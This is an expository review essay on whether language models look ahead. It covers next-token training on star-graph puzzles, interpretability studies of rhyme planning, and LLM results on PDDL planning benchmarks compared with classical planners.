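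A chain of thought removes part of the problem. A model free to invent its own example can choose the primes in its chain of thought before writing the sentence. Lin and colleagues describe this approach in general terms, as a model with hidden variables. Its drawback is that nobody can efficiently calculate the probability of a finished text, because many hidden choices might have led to it. If a user supplies N instead, the model has to factor it, as any other program would.

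Lin and colleagues also discuss energy-based models, which LeCun favours. These score a whole text instead of giving each token a probability. They can represent the difficult distributions, but they can't be sampled efficiently. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. It then proves that discarding an efficient auto-regressive model's outputs when they fail a simple test can leave a set of texts that no efficient auto-regressive model reproduces exactly. In principle, this supports Kambhampati's external verifier, but sampling may again be inefficient, because the system might have to discard an enormous number of drafts before one passes.

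### What a model can express and what it learns

All the positive results show that suitable parameters exist. Whether training finds them depends on what the training texts contain. Magen and colleagues show that their neuron can efficiently learn any polynomial-time computation from examples that include every intermediate step. If the examples contain only questions and final answers, learning is hard in the worst case, assuming, as modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

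This makes the success of reasoning models look surprising, because much of their reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. But their earlier training texts include worked solutions and mathematical derivations, so reinforcement learning can build on steps the models already write. Neither the theorems nor this explanation establishes whether those steps produce the answer. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to connect results about expressive power with the behaviour of trained models.

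In Blocks World, a model can find a valid plan without a hard search by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. A model that writes out its plan also gets at least one new pass for every move. A limit on computation per token is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-4's failures on these problems. More probably, GPT-4 had not learned a general procedure, or did not apply it when the names were unfamiliar.

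## Does next-token training teach a model to look ahead?

A short probability argument shows that a model must look ahead to predict the next token perfectly. But next-token training fails to teach any look-ahead on at least one very simple puzzle.

### Why a perfect predictor has to look ahead

The correct probability of a token is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it. Suppose the prompt is "For breakfast she had" and only four continuations are possible.

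| Continuation | Probability | Probability if she is allergic to apples |
|---|---|---|
| a pear | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| a plum | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| an apple | 0.6 | 0 |
| an egg | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The correct probability of "an" is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and it falls to 0.25 if an earlier sentence mentions the allergy. The allergy affects the first token only by changing what is likely to come second, so a model that gets both probabilities right has taken the second token into account. The model may not have listed the possibilities one by one, since it could have learned a quicker way to compute the same number.

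Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a general version. In an energy-based model, the probability of a whole answer is proportional to e raised to its score. Every such model has exactly one auto-regressive counterpart with the same probabilities. In the counterpart, the score of a possible next token y after a text s is

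q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

Here r is the token's own contribution to the score of the whole answer. V covers everything that could come afterwards, and drops out if y ends the answer:

V(s) = ln of the sum of exp(q(s, y′)) over all possible next tokens y′

If the four strings in the breakfast example have scores of ln 1, ln 2, ln 6 and ln 1, and the articles themselves contribute nothing, then V is ln 7 after "an" and ln 3 after "a". The probability of "an" is therefore 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7, as before.

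Nobody could calculate V this way for real text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Next-token training avoids the calculation by learning from one actual continuation at a time. Blondel and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest possible average −ln probability has the correct V built into its scores, and confirm this on models small enough for an exact calculation.

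The proof assumes that the model can be any function and that training finds the best one. A real model must estimate V from the earlier text alone. In the sentence about the prime factors of N, V would show which digits can begin a factor, so calculating it would mean factoring N. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence does not account for approximation or training errors.

### A puzzle that ordinary training fails to teach

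LeCun's formula for accumulating errors assumes that the model predicts most tokens accurately. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) question this assumption in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. In training, a model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens instead of its own predictions, a practice called teacher forcing. The two argue that the true tokens can reveal so much of the answer that the model never learns to look ahead.

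The puzzle is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. In this example, five arms of four nodes each extend from a central node labelled 7, and all the labels are random numbers.

- 7 → 42 → 15 → 88 → 3
- 7 → 60 → 9 → 31 → 54
- 7 → 23 → 71 → 12 → 96
- 7 → 5 → 38 → 64 → 80
- 7 → 17 → 50 → 26 → 91

The prompt lists the 20 links in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 96. The answer is 7, 23, 71, 12, 96. An easy way to find it is to work backwards from 96. The only link to 96 comes from 12, and repeating the lookup from there leads back to 7.

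After the start node, training on this answer involves four predictions.

| True tokens supplied | Token to predict | Quickest method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23 | None, because five links leave 7 |
| 7, 23 | 71 | Find the link that starts at 23 |
| 7, 23, 71 | 12 | Find the link that starts at 71 |
| 7, 23, 71, 12 | 96 | Find the link that starts at 12, or copy the goal |

Only the choice of 23 needs look-ahead. The other tokens take one lookup each, which transformers learn easily. If a model has learned this lookup and guesses evenly among the five arms, its −ln probability is ln 5 (about 1.61) for "23" and almost zero for the rest.

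To do better, the model has to trace the path back from 96 to 23, which takes three lookups in a row. The intermediate results, 12 and 71, are in the training text, but the model already predicts them the easy way, so they no longer train it to work backwards. Only the error on "23" can still do that, and getting two of the three lookups right doesn't reduce that error. If each lookup had ten candidate operations, only one combination in 1,000 would reduce it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that Kambhampati also mentions.

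The models trained on 200,000 graphs and were tested on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini, a small transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, were both trained from scratch. GPT-2 Large had already learned from ordinary text. The table shows the share of complete paths that each model got right.

| Training method | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
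| Path written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| True earlier tokens hidden | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

With ordinary training, all three models chose an arm at random. When the researchers forced them into a random arm, they followed it to its end at least 99.5 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Once GPT-Mini had the correct first node, it remained accurate even on very long paths, so the failures did not come from errors building up.

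Writing the path backwards, as 96, 12, 71, 23, 7, solves the problem because only one link leads into each node. The model can find each token with one lookup from the previous one, and it never has to choose an arm. This removes the need for look-ahead but doesn't teach the model to do it. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that the left-to-right product is only one way to factorise a distribution. However, some orders are much easier to learn than others. A chain of thought can give the same benefit if the model writes the path backwards and then copies it out forwards.

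For the last row of the table, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true earlier tokens of the answer with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. The models trained from scratch could not fit even the training examples. GPT-2 Large succeeded, and it learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked back from the goal. It therefore has enough layers to find the path before writing the first node, and it scored only 19 per cent under ordinary training because it failed to learn to do so.

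If the model's guesses on this puzzle are evenly spread, a program that checks each path and asks again will need five attempts on average to find the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that no checking afterwards can make up for this failure is therefore too strong here. With ten five-way choices in a row, however, the program would need nearly ten million attempts on average.

### Predicting several tokens at once

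Multi-token prediction is a more practical remedy. At each position, the model uses the same earlier text to predict the next token, the one after it and so on, with a separate output for each. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that generates text with only the next-token output, so the model is still auto-regressive. The paper notes that DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models have adopted multi-token prediction in some form.

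On star graphs with two arms, a 16-million-parameter transformer with ordinary next-token training stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance, however much data it had. Training it to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples.

Blocking the shortcut is only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues also tried a puzzle in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the true earlier tokens never reveal the next one. On this puzzle, ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

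They then tested two less artificial tasks. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, as in (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11) = 19. In 3-SAT, it has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds.

| Task | Next token only | Next 2 tokens | Next 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |

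The benefit is small on Countdown and very large on 3-SAT, so the cost of ordinary training depends heavily on the task.

To explain the benefit, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with two layers. One of their inputs is the sequence 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. It lists the links 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The next token should be 6, because the path is 3, 6, 0.

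The model trained on two tokens at a time works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, the final 3 copies the token just before it, which is the goal, 0, and the 0 in the link 6→0 copies the 6 before it. In the second layer, the final position finds the 0 in that link and copies the 6.

The extra output makes the first layer's part easy to learn. It is trained to predict the token after next, which is the goal, and the goal always comes just before the final token of the prompt. Because this output reads directly from the first layer, that layer gets a clear signal to look one place back. In ordinary training, the signal reaches the first layer only through the second, which initially gives every position equal weight. The correct answer, 6, is somewhere among the links and never just before the final token, so training pushes the first layer away from looking one place back.

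Huang and colleagues prove this under restrictive conditions, with some weights fixed and the two layers learning one after the other. An eight-layer transformer trained on five-arm graphs showed a similar attention pattern, but the proof doesn't cover deeper models. Blondel and colleagues replied to Bachmann and Nagarajan that the aim of next-token training is sound and the difficulty is reaching its optimum. Huang and colleagues' result supports that reply, but an optimum that training doesn't reach is little help in practice.

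### How many steps ahead

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far models can look ahead on star graphs without writing anything down. The model had to predict only the first node after the start, which removes the shortcut because there are no later nodes to predict. Each training run used graphs of a single depth (the number of nodes on each arm). The worked example above has depth 4.

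A model passed a depth if a strict statistical test showed that it did better than chance with at least one of five arm counts between 2 and 10.

| Model | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, 1.6 million parameters | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |

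Fine-tuning here means training an existing model further on the puzzle. The small transformer had perfect accuracy at depth 3 with two to five arms, but did no better than chance at depth 4. Giving it 16 or 32 layers instead of 8 made no difference. Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs had at least four nodes on each arm, so their small models were already being tested beyond this limit.

Models can apply a method to deeper graphs than they can learn it from. No fine-tuned model learned anything from training on graphs of depth 6, 7 or 8, but models that had learned the method at depth 5 still beat chance at depths up to 8. When models made errors on graphs deeper than those they had trained on, they often named a later node on the correct arm, as if they had traced back from the goal and stopped too early. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 95 per cent of these errors were of this kind.

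Models that learned to write the backward path as a chain of thought solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. Mixing easy and hard examples in training also helps. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to take at least 15 steps without writing them out, because their training included shallow problems. The ceiling therefore applies to a model that has to discover the whole method from final answers alone, using training problems that all have the same depth.

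The exact depths are less certain than the table suggests. GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs and 100 test graphs. At depth 5, it succeeded with two, three, five and ten arms but failed with four. Qwen 3 32B succeeded at that depth only with four and five arms. A fixed limit on depth would not produce such a pattern, so luck in training probably affected the results. The result for GPT-5.4 is a lower bound, because Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it. They also switched off its written reasoning, which users would normally want for a problem like this.

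### What carries over to large models

Bachmann and Nagarajan's most striking result does not hold for very large models, which they did not test. On five arms of depth 4, GPT-2 Large scored 18.9 per cent after training on the first node alone. In Xu and colleagues' version of the task, Qwen 3 8B was practically perfect after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 scored about 99 per cent from examples in the prompt. Next-token training can therefore teach look-ahead. The number of steps a model can look ahead still seems to grow slowly with size, since going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two.

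The implications for ordinary text are less clear. Star graphs are unusually hard to learn from because partial progress isn't rewarded and the random labels give no clues. Ordinary text involves both short and long dependencies, from choosing "a" or "an" to fit the next word to setting up a rhyme at the end of a line, so a model may learn easy cases first and build on them, as Saparov's model did.

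Text may also contain shortcuts like the one in the star graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex, and a later chapter reveals that Bob was a double agent who failed on purpose. A model learning to predict the later chapter has the betrayal in its context, so it can learn to explain a betrayal without learning to write one that prepares for the explanation. They conjecture that such a model would generate arbitrary twists and then force a resolution. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

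LeCun's word "reactive" is therefore too strong if it means that next-token training must produce a model that doesn't look ahead. The experiments support a narrower claim, that there is a limit to how many unwritten steps a model discovers when nothing in its training leads up to them. They cannot show how much look-ahead a large model has learned from ordinary text. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation.

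## Do trained models choose later words in advance?

If a model has chosen a later word in advance, the choice must be in the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token. Researchers look for it with probes and interventions.

A probe is a small program, often just a set of weighted sums, that researchers train to predict something from the list of numbers at one position, such as the word the model will write eight tokens later. In an intervention, researchers change the numbers while the model is running and see how the output changes. They may suppress a pattern, add one, or copy in the numbers from a run on a different text.

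Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe finds about later words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though continuing the series takes no planning. The activations at a position can also contain information that no later step uses.

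Hanna and Ameisen also distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would probably write "is" anyway, so this would not be backward planning. Backward planning is the better test of whether models are "reactive", as LeCun calls them, because it requires a later word to influence the one the model is writing now.

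### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they trained a second network to approximate the model's internal computation using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit" and found that important ones were active on the line break, before the second line began. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and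 each feature later raised the probability of its word at the end of the line.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude itself at the line break, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words "like a starving" disappeared as well as "rabbit". The "rabbit" features had been activating features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both rhyme words and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.

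They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the second line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

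The 70 per cent measures how often the model follows an injected word, not how often it chooses one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The second network may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as existence proofs. The experiment is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line, but it doesn't show how often the model does this.

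### Improvising the same rhyme

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The researchers counted a feature as planning if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word from the text. No feature met these criteria for the couplet. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where cues about sound seem to have combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". A successful rhyme is therefore not evidence that a model planned it.

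The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 short tasks it had solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. The model's solution contained `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. The comma after "marks" is there only because a sorting rule follows, and the 1 in that rule, eight tokens after the comma, selects the second item. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

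However, the criteria seem to accept some features that can't be plans. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction to write a function. The model has not yet read what the function should find at that point, so the feature can't represent a plan for this formula, though it may affect the answer. The count of 13 may therefore be too high.

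### Larger models

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether larger models plan more, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if its next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The next two did better, and the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

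Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they affected which article it chose. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. In a similar test with "is" and "are", the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that number to choose the verb, so they still wrote "there are 1 dog".

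Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in couplets, which require it over a longer distance. Near the end of the second line, the larger Qwen-3 models retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but this did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the replacement still active, the model was just as likely to reach it from the original wording. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night".

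*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, the researchers calculated the average difference between its internal activations for first lines with the two rhymes. They then added 1.5 times this difference to its activations at the end of a new first line. This changed the ending Gemma 2 9B wrote from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

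They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the same model to complete what was left. Every model produced the missing rhyme more often than chance, even for lines written without any intervention. The middle words had therefore made the rhyme more likely. The effect was generally stronger in larger models and in those trained further to follow instructions. In all 23 models, a similar intervention at the end of a question changed whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

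These results conflict less than they seem to. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the intervention still indicated which rhyme to use, which could mask any weak hint in the middle words. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme, so a weak hint was enough. But their test may also pick up a shared subject. A line that continues a poem about the moon may be likely to end in "night" or "light" even if the model has not chosen either word in advance.

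### Information that a model has but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and interventions on the same couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. This advantage grew with model size, which might suggest that large models choose their rhymes at the line break.

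The interventions show otherwise for most of them. Ma and Rui replaced the model's activations at one position with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model's second line then took that rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
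| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for the last word are not surprising, since replacing its numbers is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, replacing the numbers at the last word stopped working and replacing them at the line break started working. The model therefore seems to move the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break in this model and in Gemma 2 9B, but not in the other models they tested.

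Ma and Rui used only five pairs of couplets for the interventions, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between models is too large to be sampling error. It also shows that size alone does not determine where a model stores the rhyme, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the line break. The Llama and Qwen models may still plan ahead in another way, by using the first line's last word as they generate the second line.

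### Preparation or by-product

The activations a model computes at one token can help it predict later tokens, even if training never shaped them for that purpose. Information about a sentence's subject, for example, can help predict both the next word and many words after it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls such by-products "breadcrumbs". It uses "pre-caching" for computation that a model does specifically for later tokens.

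To separate the two, Wu and colleagues blocked part of the usual training signal. Normally, an error on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens, because attention connects them. Without this adjustment, the resulting "myopic" model could still read its earlier results, but training no longer made those results more useful for later tokens.

The first test was an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to add up the sines of the previous ten inputs. With ordinary training, a small transformer computed each sine when the input arrived and stored it for later. The myopic version did little or no better than a model that always answered zero.

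Wu and colleagues got a very different result with ordinary text. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and measured the average −ln probability of the next token, where lower is better.

| Model | Average −ln probability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to results from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The difference of 0.12 means that the myopic model typically gave the actual next token about 11 per cent less probability. Removing access to earlier results made a difference 17 times as large, so most of the benefit of those results in this small model was a by-product of predicting the immediate next token.

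Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues began these experiments with models that had already been through ordinary training, so part of the loss may come from adapting to the new rule. The training texts were also at most 64 tokens long. And pre-caching doesn't always involve choosing a later word, since a model can store a sine for a possible question without choosing what to write.

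### Foresight in prose and chains of thought

In rhyming verse, a model can tell that a rhyme is due at the end of the line. Ordinary prose rarely has such a requirement, and the evidence there suggests that models look much less far ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes on general text and found that the probes grew steadily less accurate for tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guessing common tokens.

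In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed chains of thought on 12 kinds of task from Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Foresight extended further in tasks such as counting digits or following links around a loop, where the chain of thought repeats a regular pattern.

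They also tested whether the final answer was present before the model had worked it out. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer as the smaller model counted. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Point in the chain of thought | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Three digits left to count | 0.49 |
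| Two left | 0.51 |
| One left | 0.51 |
| All counted | 0.97 |

In this task, the model does not seem to compute the answer first and then write steps to match it. On common-sense and factual questions, probes could often detect the likely answer within the first few tokens. But this early signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain of thought, so Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression of the answer, not a plan for reaching it.

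This study used only probes, and a failed probe is weaker evidence than a failed intervention because the information might be spread over several positions or be in a form the probe can't detect. A model may also have little need to look ahead when it can write down partial results.

### How far "reactive" still applies

If "reactive" means that no later word ever influences the current one, Claude 3.5 Haiku is not reactive. It wrote "like" partly because of the word "rabbit", which was still three words away and had been active as a candidate since before the line began.

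The word is harder to dismiss as a description of how models usually write. The best evidence shows models choosing words only a short distance ahead, from one word when Qwen-3 picks "a" or "an" to about a line in verse. In these cases, grammar or verse form also narrows down where the later word will go. None of the experiments shows a model deciding on a paragraph's main point before writing it.

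These findings also don't show that the models deliberate. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, but Lindsey and colleagues did not report that the model compared the lines each word would lead to. The findings may understate what newer models can do, since the largest open model in these studies had 70 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old.

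## Can language models solve planning problems?

By planning, Kambhampati means finding a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a start state to a goal, which is very different from choosing a rhyme a line in advance. A program can check exactly whether any such sequence works, even when people disagree about how a model found it.

### A small problem with blocks

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave their model a solved example with four blocks. At the start, b1 is on b4, b4 is on b2, and b3 stands alone. The goal is to put b2 on b1 and b4 on b3. The hand can take only the top block of a stack.

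| Action | Stacks, bottom block first | In the hand |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | b2 b4 b1 / b3 | – |
| Take b1 off b4 | b2 b4 / b3 | b1 |
| Put b1 on the table | b2 b4 / b3 / b1 | – |
| Take b4 off b2 | b2 / b3 / b1 | b4 |
| Put b4 on b3 | b2 / b3 b4 / b1 | – |
| Pick up b2 | b3 b4 / b1 | b2 |
| Put b2 on b1 | b3 b4 / b1 b2 | – |

Three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, so any plan needs at least six actions. But working toward one goal can obstruct the other. If the hand puts b1 on b3 in the second action, it breaks no rule and can still put b2 on b1 later. However, b1 is then where b4 has to go, so the hand must take the new stack apart to finish.

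Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the possible actions, and a task file lists the objects, the start state and the goal. In PDDL, taking one block off another looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
    (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
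```

A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken, and valid if it also ends in a state that satisfies the goal. The standard verifier, a program called VAL, steps through a plan and reports the first action that breaks a rule.

Obfuscation replaces every meaningful name with a random string. The same action might become:

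```
(:action k7q
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (vu2 ?x ?y) (m9d ?x) (zr4))
  :effect (and (p3w ?x) (m9d ?y)
    (not (vu2 ?x ?y)) (not (m9d ?x)) (not (zr4))))
```

Both versions have the same logic, and an ordinary planner (a program that searches for plans) does equally well on both because it doesn't use the meaning of the words. A language model that relies on what it has read about hands and blocks can't use that knowledge when the words change.

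### Kambhampati's verdict

Kambhampati's group turned its tests into a benchmark called PlanBench. In a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, he wrote that the rising scores did not impress him because GPT-4's 30 per cent in Blocks World might come from a larger store of examples. He compared this to the interview question "why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates who heard it had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. GPT-4's score collapsed when he disguised the names in the problems, which suggested that it had relied on stored examples.

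He concluded that nothing in the studies showed that GPT-4 could produce executable plans by itself. Three in ten of its plans were valid, so his claim is about where those plans came from, and the evidence for it is the collapse in performance.

Kambhampati also wrote that if further training on planning problems raised a model's score, the training would only have turned planning into retrieval from memory. If that reasoning applied to all training, no result could refute his claim. The claim is testable, however, if high scores on new problems with disguised names count against it, as the logic of his own test implies.

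*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models cannot plan by themselves and recommends pairing them with an external verifier. The group later tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that reasoning models did markedly better but remained unreliable on larger and disguised problems. When a Blocks World problem had no solution, o1-preview recognised this only 27 per cent of the time. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports that o1-preview solved 10 to 12 per cent of problems in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

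### 360 new problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder problems than PlanBench. PlanBench's Blocks World problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 actions. The paper's have up to 477 blocks, and some of the plans have more than 1,000 actions.

The test used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 new problems for each, so a model was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. For comparison, three ordinary planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won tracks of the 2023 competition.

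| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 still behaved as Kambhampati would predict and lost all 20 of its successes when the names changed. GPT-5 kept about three-quarters of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94 per cent. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much because OpenAI trained it specifically for problems that require reasoning.

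Several of the valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. A plan is invalid if even one action has an unmet precondition, so a text that only resembles a plan would fail the check.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized the domain despite the disguise. For example, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the pushing of boxes. It consistently recognized four of the domains and never recognized the other four.

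| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | Recognised in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
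| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

The disguise reduced the number of problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others, a loss of seven in each group. If recognition explained the high score, most of the loss would have been in the domains that the model failed to recognise. The model might have recognised some domains without writing that it had, but the meaning of the words clearly contributed little to its success.

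### How good the comparison with planners is

The claim that a language model now outperforms the best planners is less secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the 360 problems than Scorpion Maidu, with one attempt at each. Differences of a few problems may well be due to chance, since the same model solved four more Transport problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones.

The lead also depends on the choice of domains. It comes mainly from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Scorpion Maidu did better in four of the eight domains and solved almost twice as many Rovers problems. Using the best of the three planners for each domain, chosen in hindsight, would solve 253 problems, more than any model did.

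Planners and models also used very different resources. The planners ran on one processor core and typically took seconds on the problems they solved, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. The planners might have solved more of the hard problems with more time or memory.

When a planner fails, it returns no plan, but a language model may return a plan that doesn't work, and someone has to run a verifier to find out.

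### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They consider finding a shortest plan to be a fundamentally harder problem, on which ordinary planners still have a decisive advantage.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on shortest plans in Blocks World. In most of their problems, the blocks in the goal start in different stacks. The hand must put every block above them on the table and then move each goal block except the lowest, so the shortest plan has this many actions:

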